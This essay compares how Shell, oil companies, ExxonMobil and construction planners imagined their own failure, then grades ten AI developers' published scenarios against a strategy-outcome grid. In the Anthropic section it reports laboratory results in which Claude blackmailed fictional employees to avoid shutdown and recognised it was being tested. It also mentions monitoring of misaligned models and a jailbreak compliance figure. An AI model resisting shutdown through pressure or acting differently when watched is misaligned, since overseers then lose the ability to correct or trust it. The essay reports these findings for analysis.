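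Shell's 1971 set of scenarios had four futures. In one, everything continued as before. Wack thought such futures rarely came true but included one because managers dismiss a set if none of its futures reflects their own expectations. In the others, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take, the world economy grew half as fast, or coal and nuclear power expanded at oil's expense. Shell's planners therefore showed top management unwelcome futures, but the managers saw nothing they could act on. Wack blamed the scenarios, which listed uncertainties without giving anyone a basis for judging them.

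The planners next studied what each important player wanted. They calculated that Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, so Iran would have good reason to stop increasing production and charge more for its oil. This gave managers a reason to expect a price rise, not just a warning that one was possible. The introduction to Wack's article credits the method with preparing Shell for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers write in the *Harvard Business Review* (2013) that the planners foresaw the decade's crises "to some extent", but that prediction was never really the purpose.

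Much of this success story comes from people who worked for Shell. Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, is less flattering. Around 1970, both the oil producers' cartel OPEC and the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, were arguing that oil was a limited resource. Andersson argues that Shell responded with scenarios depicting a future oil market full of innovation and sustainable solutions. Shell also shared its first scenarios with British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC. Shell could therefore use the same documents to test a strategy internally and to promote it to outsiders, and Anthropic's 2028 paper is hard to interpret for the same reason.

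The archives contain almost no mention of the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and Andersson concludes that Shell's scenarios did not deal with carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. The archives do not show whether anyone avoided the subject deliberately. The planners considered how governments, rivals and the economy might affect the oil business, but not what would happen to the world if the business did well. A future in which Shell sold all the oil it hoped to sell and damaged the climate as a result would have been an own-failure scenario. An AI developer could follow Shell's method faithfully and leave the same gap if it wrote scenarios about Chinese rivals, chip shortages and hostile regulators but none about harm caused by its own models.

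### Whether foresight pays

Researchers use the term corporate foresight for how companies notice changes early, interpret them and try out responses. Most of the evidence that it helps comes from case studies. *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) instead followed large European companies for seven years. In 2008, managers at 83 companies answered questions about how complex and volatile their business was and how developed their foresight practices were. Rohrbeck and Kum classed the 36 percent of companies whose practices matched their needs as "vigilant". Another 16 percent did more than they needed, and the rest did too little.

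In 2015, vigilant companies had an average profitability of 16 percent, compared with an industry average of 12 percent. Their stock market value had grown by 75 percent since 2008, compared with 25 percent for the whole sample. They made up 63 percent of the companies that were much more profitable than their industry and 24 percent of those that were much less profitable. Rohrbeck and Kum consider this strong evidence that foresight improves performance.

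The data do not support such a firm conclusion. Profit figures were available for only 70 of the companies and market values for 42. The researchers counted any difference above 15 percent as significant, which is a rule of thumb, not a statistical test, and they did not control for research spending or earlier performance. A well-run company may be good at both foresight and making money without either causing the other.

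To check for this, Rohrbeck and Kum compared preparedness with profit in 2008 alone and found the opposite pattern, with the most profitable companies less prepared than the least profitable ones. They interpret this as a sign that foresight takes time to raise profits. But it also means that vigilant companies tended to start with low profits, and companies tend to recover somewhat after a bad year whatever they do. That recovery may explain some of the later improvement.

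Even proof that foresight benefits companies would not show much about whether they imagine their own failure. Only one of the 35 questions about foresight practices asked whether people in the company frequently challenge its basic assumptions. Many of the others asked about scanning the outside world and about links between departments. In *Corporate foresight*, Rohrbeck and Gemünden (2011) drew on 107 interviews and 19 multinational companies to identify three roles for foresight. It can find new technologies and customer needs, help a company choose new lines of business, or act as an "opponent" that challenges projects already under way. Few companies used it as an opponent, and in most companies nobody questioned a project's aims after the initial decision.

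*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises an insider's study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of private spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought it unrealistic that companies would ever fly people into space. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own, which kept their usual assumptions. SpaceX has carried NASA's astronauts since 2020. The centre did gradually take up the team's idea of working as a link between commercial and international partners, but this took years. An AI developer that is wrong about its safety strategy may not have years to change it.

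Compulsory reporting does not solve the problem by itself. Chermack and colleagues also describe a study of the climate scenarios of 24 major Australian companies, published as the country moved towards mandatory reporting. Most companies gave little detail about how they built their scenarios, and only some could point to an investment or business model that had changed as a result. Unlike banks whose regulators set their stress-test scenarios, the companies chose their own temperatures and data, so they could pick favourable futures.

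### Oil companies' routes to 1.5 °C

Oil companies now publish scenarios in which the world limits climate change, starting from that result and describing a way to reach it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming "well below 2 °C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. *Institutional decarbonization scenarios evaluated against the Paris Agreement 1.5 °C goal* (Brecha, Ganti and colleagues, 2022) checks six scenarios that their publishers described as consistent with one or both of these aims. Four came from Shell, BP and the Norwegian company Equinor, and two from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments.

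The publishers had assessed their own pathways, often in ways that outsiders could not retrace, and most had counted only carbon dioxide from energy and industry. Brecha and colleagues assessed all six the same way. They aligned each pathway with the same historical emissions and extended it to 2100 if it stopped earlier. They estimated missing gases, such as methane, from a large set of scenarios assembled for the UN's climate science panel. They then ran the emissions through a simple climate model with 600 different settings to estimate the probability of each level of warming.

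A pathway had to meet three conditions to count as compatible with the agreement:

- The chance of exceeding 1.5 °C never rises above 66 percent, and is no more than 50 percent in 2100.
- The chance of staying below 2 °C is always close to 90 percent or higher.
- Greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero in the second half of the century.

| Pathway | Publisher's claim | Peak warming | Highest chance of exceeding 1.5 °C | Chance of exceeding 1.5 °C in 2100 | Highest chance of exceeding 2 °C |
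|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell Sky 1.5 | 1.5 °C in 2100 after a high overshoot | 1.81 °C | 86% | 60% | 29% |
| Equinor Rebalance | Well below 2 °C | 1.73 °C | 78% | 64% | 23% |
| BP Rapid | Well below 2 °C | 1.73 °C | 78% | 61% | 23% |
| IEA Sustainable Development | Well below 2 °C | 1.68 °C | 73% | 55% | 19% |
| BP Net Zero | 1.5 °C | 1.65 °C | 71% | 36% | 16% |
| IEA Net Zero | Even chance of staying below 1.5 °C | 1.56 °C | 58% | 18% | 11% |

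Only the IEA's Net Zero pathway passed Brecha and colleagues' test, and it would have been placed in a worse category under one of the other methods for estimating missing gases. Shell's pathway missed by the most, and its warming in 2100 was more likely than not to exceed 1.5 °C, contrary to Shell's claim. BP's Net Zero pathway ended the century at about 1.5 °C, as BP had claimed, but exceeded that level by too much beforehand. Equinor Rebalance and BP Rapid failed partly because Brecha and colleagues interpreted "well below 2 °C" as about a 90 percent chance of staying below 2 °C, and these pathways had a 77 percent chance. The Paris Agreement gives no probabilities, so a company could defend a looser reading.

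The failing pathways mostly kept using too much fossil fuel. In Shell's pathway, the world used 50 percent more energy than in scenarios that meet the goal, and relied heavily on land to absorb carbon dioxide. Equinor's pathway kept energy use low, but each unit of energy still released about 40 percent as much carbon as in 2010, and meeting the goal required 5 to 10 percent.

All four company pathways therefore failed, and those examined in detail allowed for more of the publisher's product than a successful pathway would. Self-interest seems to have contributed, but it can't be the only cause of such errors, because the IEA doesn't sell oil and one of its two pathways also failed. Six pathways are too few to tell how much self-interest contributed.

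The companies had presented these futures as successes, but several belonged under failure in the grid once outsiders calculated the temperatures they implied. Outsiders could do this because the scenarios included numbers and climate scientists had an independent model for calculating temperatures from emissions. Nobody has a model for calculating, from an AI developer's safety strategy, the probability that its systems stay under control, so readers of an optimistic AI scenario have no way to recalculate its outcome.

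Publishing such numbers carries legal risk. In 2021 a Dutch court drew on scenarios from Shell and the IEA when it ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. An appeal court later overturned the order, but any company's lawyers could still conclude from the case that detailed scenarios are a liability. An AI developer that described how its own model might cause a disaster would be providing evidence for anyone who sued it afterwards.

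### What ExxonMobil's scientists expected

Readers cannot tell from a published pathway whether its publisher believes it. ExxonMobil is unusual because outsiders can compare its published statements with its internal documents, which journalists began to uncover in 2015. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. They found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003 and compared them with the warming that followed. Twelve of the projections came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with academics.

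Ten of ExxonMobil's 16 projections were consistent with observed temperatures, and the number rose to 12 after adjusting for actual greenhouse gas emissions. On average, the company projected 0.20 °C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 °C in models by academics and governments. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures will not change. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67 percent, and the academic and government projections averaged 69 percent.

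The company's scientists show little sign of wishful thinking, although the result was very bad news for their employer. This fits the laboratory finding that people's wishes affect the probabilities they state less than they affect their yes-or-no predictions. The scientists also worked with outsiders and had to get their papers past reviewers, which may have helped.

ExxonMobil's public message differed from its own projections. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody understood the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions, and in 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent". The company's projections were only slightly more uncertain than independent ones, and their range of uncertainty excluded the possibility that people were having no effect on the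 climate.

The gap between the company's private and public accounts is about as clear a sign of strategic misrepresentation as exists, but it doesn't prove that any particular executive lied. Raymond and Tillerson may have talked themselves into doubting their own scientists, which would be motivated reasoning. Some of the science was also public, since five of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to divest from them. Their politics could have affected which public statements they chose to quote, but not the temperature record.

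Unlike ExxonMobil's leaders, the leaders of AI developers talk openly about severe danger. Amodei has publicly estimated the chance of catastrophe, so his company can hardly be hiding that the risk exists. It could still be hiding something narrower, such as how many of its staff think the strategy would fail even if everyone followed it. To find out, an investigator would need public and private figures for the same quantity, which for ExxonMobil was warming per decade. One candidate for AI developers is the probability that a safety method will be ready before the model that requires it.

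### Construction estimates and how to correct them

The best-known study of cost forecasts is *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), in which Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared estimates with final costs for 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. Adjusted for inflation, the average overrun was 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

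Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes. A promoter whose estimate is too low is more likely to win approval, and the real cost emerges only once construction is well under way. They concluded that strategic misrepresentation explained the pattern best. They also cited interviews by the American planner Martin Wachs, in which forecasters described pressure to produce figures that favoured a project. In later work, Flyvbjerg gave more weight to sincere optimism, especially where political pressure is weak.

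Oddvar Osland and Arvid Strand objected in 2010 that overruns alone cannot show what planners intended. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that comparing an early estimate with the final bill mixes forecasting errors with later changes to the project, such as extra stations. Flyvbjerg answered that the early estimate is the right one to judge, because politicians relied on it when they decided to build.

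*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013), by Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau, makes the more damaging point that selection can produce overruns without any bias. Suppose two railways would each actually cost 100, and honest estimators are equally likely to say 80 or 120 for each. The government builds whichever looks cheaper. Three times in four, at least one estimate will be 80, and the railway that gets built will overrun. The estimators have nothing to learn from this, because their errors already average zero. This explanation answers both of Flyvbjerg's arguments, but it only works where several projects really compete.

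This kind of selection probably affects AI as well. Investors and governments choose among companies that each claim to have a workable plan for safe AI, and they will tend to back the plans that look quickest and cheapest. The winning plan is therefore likely to be too optimistic, even if every company made its estimate in good faith. The self-selection among staff described earlier would add to the error.

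Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, does not require knowing who was lying. The forecaster sets aside the details of the project, finds a group of similar completed projects, and looks at how far their costs exceeded their estimates. The forecaster then raises the new estimate by enough to give the desired chance of staying within budget.

An early application was a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added about 25 percent for surprises, for a total of roughly £320 million. In the reference class of past rail projects, half had overrun by more than 40 percent and a fifth by more than 57 percent. For an even chance of staying within budget, the city therefore needed £255 million × 1.40, or £357 million, which was already more than the promoters' total. For an 80 percent chance, it needed £255 million × 1.57, or £400 million.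 The city eventually opened one shortened line, made from parts of several planned ones, at a reported cost of £776 million. That was a different project, so its cost doesn't test the forecast, but it is a reminder that a few rail projects overrun by far more than the rest.

The method's accuracy depends on the reference class, and for the largest questions about AI nobody knows which class to use. A developer might compare its next model with its previous ones, none of which caused a catastrophe. A critic might answer that those models were too weak to cause one, and propose comparing the next model with first attempts at dangerous technologies instead. The two classes give very different probabilities, and nobody yet has the data to choose between them.

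Schedules are easier to forecast because a developer can use its own records of past safety projects and models. For example, if its safety work usually finishes late and its models usually come out on time, it could calculate how often a model is likely to arrive before the methods meant to control it. The result would be the probability of a scenario in which the developer's own strategy fails.

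## The futures that AI developers have published

Ten documents from five developers are enough for a first trial of the grid, which sorts imagined futures by whether the developer's strategy goes ahead and whether things turn out well. Each document either describes a future in some detail or sets out a plan for reaching one. Five come from Anthropic or Amodei, two from OpenAI or one of its researchers, and one each from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

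This is a convenience sample drawn heavily from one company. It deliberately includes documents that seemed likely to contain a scenario in which the developer's own strategy fails, because a few good counterexamples would weaken the claim more than many confirmations would strengthen it. The number of filled cells is therefore a poor guide to how common such scenarios are. No well-known study has done a systematic content analysis, which would collect everything the developers published over a fixed period and have several readers classify each document separately to see whether they agreed.

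### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic argues that computing power largely decides who leads in AI, and that China cannot make enough advanced chips of its own. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close by smuggling chips, using American chips in foreign data centres, and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). If the US government stops these practices, Anthropic argues, the American lead could grow to 12 to 24 months.

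In the first future, the US government has acted. All frontier developers are American, and American models reach abilities in 2028 that China won't have until 2029 or 2030. AI brings unprecedented economic growth and makes American networks harder to hack. The lead attracts allies and talent, which extend it, and the Chinese government has more reason to cooperate on governing AI.

In the second future, Washington has left the loopholes open and loosened some controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China puts them to use faster. Its military hackers get into infrastructure around the world, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. This future is close to the present, since Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months". The paper's announcement describes a worse outcome, with Chinese companies "even overtaking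 America", which does not happen in the scenario.

Anthropic's plan could fail if China catches up despite the controls. Anthropic considers this possibility in the body of the paper, but neither of the paper's two futures shows the controls failing. Some critics say that controls push China to build its own chip industry, and Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily before the controls began and that China's chipmakers are still far behind. Others say that scarcity will force Chinese developers to find cleverer methods, and Anthropic replies that finding them also takes computing power.

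The plan could also fail even if America gets its lead. An American company could lose control of a model, or an American government could turn AI on its own citizens, but neither happens in either future. Anthropic argues that a lead would help with safety because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. But the American developers in the first future would still be racing one another. The paper does not explain why they would use a two-year lead over China to be more careful, and in 2028 they are still releasing models with sudden jumps in ability.

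The evidence on safety has the same gap. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also reports a US government finding that, when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, but they don't show whether American developers are careful enough.

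Anthropic comes closest to describing a future in which its own strategy fails when it divides the AI competition into four fronts. The first three are building the best models, using them at home and selling them abroad. The fourth is "resilience", meaning political stability while AI changes the economy. A country could win on the first three fronts and lose on the fourth, and the strategy would then have failed. Anthropic calls resilience important but doesn't discuss it in the rest of the paper.

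### Ding's objections and the replies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes ChinAI, lists seven of Anthropic's assumptions that he considers unfounded. One is that only two futures are possible, one in which the world follows Anthropic's advice and one in which it lives under authoritarian AI. Another is that armies will field new AI abilities in "weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies and found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity, for example, took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also doubts that China would put AI to use faster than America if their models were equally good, since Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

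If Ding is right, the second future is much less frightening than Anthropic suggests. America could ignore the advice, China could catch up, and little might change for a decade. That outcome would belong in the cell where the strategy is not carried out and things go well, which Anthropic also left empty. The drawbacks of chip controls, such as encouraging China to become self-sufficient, would then matter more.

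Only one of the seven assumptions directly concerns whether Anthropic's preferred future would be safe. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a theoretical paper on AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. In one version of their model, adding teams makes a race more dangerous at low levels of capability but less dangerous at higher ones. Ding also warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, though he accepts that they may be worth it.

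Chinese reactions partly support that warning. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticised the company for advising tougher measures instead of dialogue. When Amodei later called for slower AI development, the state-backed *Global Times* described his essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). But this anger is weak evidence of how Beijing would negotiate, because state media may be trying to influence American policy. Anthropic suspects them of doing so when they call chip controls futile.

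A good defence of Anthropic is that the paper is openly advocacy, with a section on the company's policy objective and a list of measures it supports. A second, weaker defence is that Anthropic calls the two futures hypothetical and says they are there to "help illustrate" the effects of policy. The summary also states that the bad future "happens if policymakers don't build on our existing lead", which is a causal claim that readers can fairly ask for evidence of.

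Ding may also underrate how fast AI is changing. He jokes that people have been telling him since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. A reader who had learned a lot from his book replied that he was too dismissive of the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. An example from the 2028 paper supports this criticism. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and that month Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. The new ability spread in weeks, although a software team can adopt a new tool much more easily than an army can.

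Ding says it would be useful to sketch alternative scenarios but does not do so. Others have begun to describe one. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at Anthropic's Chinese competitor DeepSeek. Liu imagines that AI will lead either to communism or to the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few technology companies control most resources. He invites readers to guess which would result if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

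In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for safety research, and then resume development. CA23 objects that the lead will probably be less than a month, which would leave little time for that research. Anthropic might not accept this description of its strategy. But legislators would need to see this kind of future, in which the company follows its plan and runs out of the time the plan depends on.

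### Three economic futures from the same company

In September 2026, the company's Anthropic Institute published a more technical set of scenarios, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy until 2030 as a large collection of tasks. They estimate the share of tasks that AI can affect and multiply it by how widely people use AI for them. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks and people use it in 60 percent of those cases, so AI is involved in 30 percent of tasks. They also have to assume how much AI raises productivity, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

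The table shows the results for 2030. Cognitive workers are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, who make up about 62 percent of the workforce.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work fully automated | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
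| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive workers' pay compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Workers' share of national income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The extreme scenario is not simply optimistic. Unemployment is higher than it was after the 2008 financial crisis. Workers receive 45.2 percent of an economy that is 32.4 percent larger, which is about the same income as the 60 percent they would have received of the smaller economy (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60). Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. People also use AI the most in this scenario, so Anthropic has published a future in which the commercial success of companies like itself puts a large number of people out of work. Shell's scenarios included no comparable future for climate change until the late 1980s.

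But the scenarios also leave out some of the worst possibilities. The first finding in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a version for the general public, is that "AI grows the economy in every scenario". The model almost guarantees this result. In it, AI always raises productivity on the tasks it affects, and nothing can cancel the gains, because Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophes, financial crises and the fall in demand when people lose their jobs and spend less. They warn that some of these could matter in any of the scenarios. The model also leaves out how governments would respond, so readers cannot see whether a particular policy would protect the people who lose out.

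The choice of scenarios also matters, because in all three the harm to workers grows along with the gains, so there is always plenty of new wealth to compensate them. Even in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead.

A footnote describes a worse combination, in which AI is only as capable and widely used as in the substantial scenario but displaces workers as harshly as in the extreme one, and the supply of capital is slow to expand. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total pay falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gains. Korinek and colleagues say the inputs are within the ranges they consider, but this future is not one of the three that most readers will see.

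Some of the omissions make the scenarios less favourable to AI. For example, the model leaves out some of the ways automated research could speed up further automation, which would raise growth. The public version also lists criticisms that Anthropic has not yet resolved. Some outside economists thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what AI is already doing. The scenarios are easier to check than most because they depend on quantities such as how many firms use AI and how long displaced workers take to find jobs, so data from the next few years will show which scenario is closest.

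Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the three scenarios and say that nobody can yet rule any of them out. They compare the scenarios with a survey of 10,980 American adults, whose typical answers imply something like the substantial scenario. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a future closest to the extreme scenario. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated his prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and his suggestion that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. The economists speak only for themselves, not for Anthropic, but readers would learn more if they said how likely they think their chief executive's future is.

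### Anthropic's own accounts of failure

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios that Convergence Analysis quoted. Anthropic's strategy is to build frontier models in order to do safety research on them. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is unachievable, and Anthropic thinks nobody should build very advanced AI. If the problem turns out to be nearly unsolvable, the company suggests halting AI progress while safety research continues. It warns that a pessimistic world might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so it concludes that it should act as if it may be in the pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it is not.

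Anthropic also recognises that its strategy could do harm if research meant to make AI safe speeds up the release of dangerous systems. It concedes that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development" in expecting rapid progress. The optimistic scenario is unusual for a company to publish because it makes Anthropic's own safety work much less important. In it, existing methods are already almost good enough to make AI safe.

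In a note on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Andy Matuschak complained that the document does not discuss how other developers would respond to Anthropic's work, or the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, who would all benefit from moving faster. The company's candour is limited in this last respect, since the document describes no future in which Anthropic cuts corners to make money.

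Amodei has written one hopeful essay and one worried one. The hopeful one, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), describes what could happen "if everything goes right", including cures for many diseases, so it covers only success. He says he usually writes about risks instead because market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions can greatly change the risks, and because companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists. The first reason is a form of deliberate planning, but Amodei uses it to explain why he writes about failure.

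Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* covers AI systems that turn against people, misuse by terrorists, seizures of power, economic disruption and the indirect effects of rapid change. He reports that in laboratory experiments Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being shut down. Another Claude model recognised that it was being tested, so a dangerous model might behave well until its release. Amodei thinks that training probably contains a vast number of hidden traps, some of which may become evident only when it is too late. This outlines a future in which his company's strategy fails because of a problem in its own training.

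He does not develop it into a story. He is optimistic that better training, research into how models work, monitoring and legislation can together deal with the danger, and he worries most about the legislation and the least responsible companies. He also lists AI companies among those that could seize power, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say. He puts them fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. He suggests that an AI company could brainwash its users, but does not say what might lead Anthropic to do it.

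Quartz saw the essay partly as "a positioning statement" that presents Anthropic as the only company voicing its worries in public. The essay would serve that purpose whether or not Amodei believes all of it, so his motives cannot be determined from the text. His later behaviour provides a little more evidence. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but in September, as The Straits Times reported, he called for slower development. Someone planning deliberately would be willing to change plans, but in January Amodei had said only that stronger evidence of danger would justify stronger measures, without specifying what evidence.

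### A premortem by an OpenAI researcher

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, wrote something close to a premortem for the whole field in July 2026, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, on the blog Windows on Theory. Writing in a personal capacity, he assumes that AI has gone very badly for the United States or humanity and sorts the possible causes into five families:

- People use AI to carry out a catastrophic attack, for example with biological weapons.
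- AI systems disempower people or cause mass harm.
- A few people gain control of a democracy, through extreme wealth or authoritarian use of AI.
- AI shifts the balance of power towards authoritarian countries.
- Many smaller problems combine into a "hot mess", much as several tensions combined to start the First World War.

He thinks a hot mess would be the likeliest of these if things did go badly, though he expects them to go well.

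Barak's employer, OpenAI, has long favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing each new generation of models widely so that the company and society can learn from it. Barak defends this practice, and in his detailed example of a hot mess, governments abandon it. Job losses turn the public against AI, new data centres slow down, and computing power runs short. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the American government panics and stops the general release of new models. The best systems remain inside the laboratories and national security agencies, China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. The story belongs in the same cell as Anthropic's second future for 2028 because disaster comes after people give up the developer's strategy.

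In other passages, Barak links bad outcomes more closely to the developers. He expects misalignment, the failure of models to behave as people intend, either to grow or to shrink as AI systems help build their successors. He thinks developers can make it shrink, but warns that "we could end up in a bad place" if it grows. He also suggests that a permanent ruling class might consist of people who made their fortunes in AI. In both scenarios the developers' own strategy fails, but he gives each only a few sentences. Barak may have chosen his longer example because he finds it more plausible, and nothing in the essay shows that his job influenced the choice.

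### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is the company's official account of its strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. Altman describes new wealth and scientific discoveries, but also says that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could do "grievous harm to the world". He promises to change the policy of continuous release significantly if its harms begin to outweigh its benefits. He therefore addresses the possibility that the strategy itself will prove mistaken, which most such documents do not, but he does not describe what that would look like or how the company would measure it.

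Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, is a research plan with two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that has acceptable goals. They then monitor it and restrict its access to limit the damage if that training fails. The plan therefore allows for the failure of the first defence, but it has no equivalent provision for both failing together.

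Shah and colleagues also define "structural risks", in which harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no single one of them could have prevented it by behaving differently. The result could therefore be bad even if every developer followed its safety plan, which is almost a definition of the own-failure cell. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves structural risks to others, which is reasonable for a technical paper provided that others do study them.

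Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a much shorter document, *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), with the same structure as Anthropic's 2028 paper. In the good future, everyone has a superintelligent assistant that helps them pursue their own goals, which is what Meta proposes to build. In the bad one, superintelligence replaces much of society, an outcome Zuckerberg associates with rivals who want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating work. He acknowledges that superintelligence will raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be careful about which models it makes freely available. But he does not consider a future in which Meta gives everyone a superintelligent assistant and some people use theirs to attack others.

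In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says the company plans to build advanced AI that serves people within limits, and he contrasts this with a race to build systems of unlimited autonomy. He admits that nobody has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are, but he treats this as a reason to prefer Microsoft's approach. He does not describe a future in which Microsoft's own system gets past the limits set for it.

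### Filling in the grid

In the table, "detailed" means that a document describes a future at some length, and "brief" means that it does so in only a passage or two. The second column gives the strategy each document was judged against.

| Document | Strategy | Carried out, went well | Carried out, went badly | Not carried out, went well | Not carried out, went badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2028 paper | Keep chips and American models from China | Detailed | None | None | Detailed |
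| Korinek and colleagues | Wide use of AI | Detailed | Detailed, for jobs and pay | Detailed | None |
| Anthropic, *Core views* | Build frontier models to study safety | Brief | Brief | Brief | Brief |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Build powerful AI and manage its risks | Detailed | None | None | None |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Careful training, chip controls, limited regulation | Brief | Brief | None | Detailed |
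| Barak | Release models widely, in steps | Brief | Brief | None | Detailed |
| OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Release models widely, in steps | Brief | Brief | None | Brief |
| Google DeepMind, research plan | Train models safely, then monitor and restrict them | Brief | Brief | None | Detailed |
| Meta, *Personal Superintelligence* | Give everyone a superintelligent assistant | Brief | None | None | Brief |
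| Microsoft, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* | Build superintelligence within limits | Detailed | None | None | Brief |

Six of the ten documents include the possibility that the developer's own strategy fails, but mostly in passing. The only detailed case is about jobs and pay, and governments could in principle repair much of that damage with taxes and transfers. None of the documents describes a developer that follows its own safety plan and still loses control of a model. They describe in much more detail what happens when governments ignore developers' advice or less careful people get hold of the technology.

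This result depends heavily on how one defines the strategy. Someone who thinks the real strategy is simply to build very powerful AI would count nearly every disaster in Amodei's and Barak's essays as a failure of that strategy. The narrower definitions are more useful for judging a particular policy, such as chip controls or wide release, but fewer scenarios count as own-failures under them. Another reader could reasonably change several entries.

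The developers' answers to the further questions are more consistent. None of the six documents gives a probability for the scenario in which its own strategy fails, although Barak says which of his five families he thinks is most likely. The failures usually result from the difficulty of the problem or the combined behaviour of many parties, and hardly ever from greed or bad management at the company concerned. *Core views* and *Planning for AGI and beyond* both mention changing course, but neither gives a threshold that outsiders could check.

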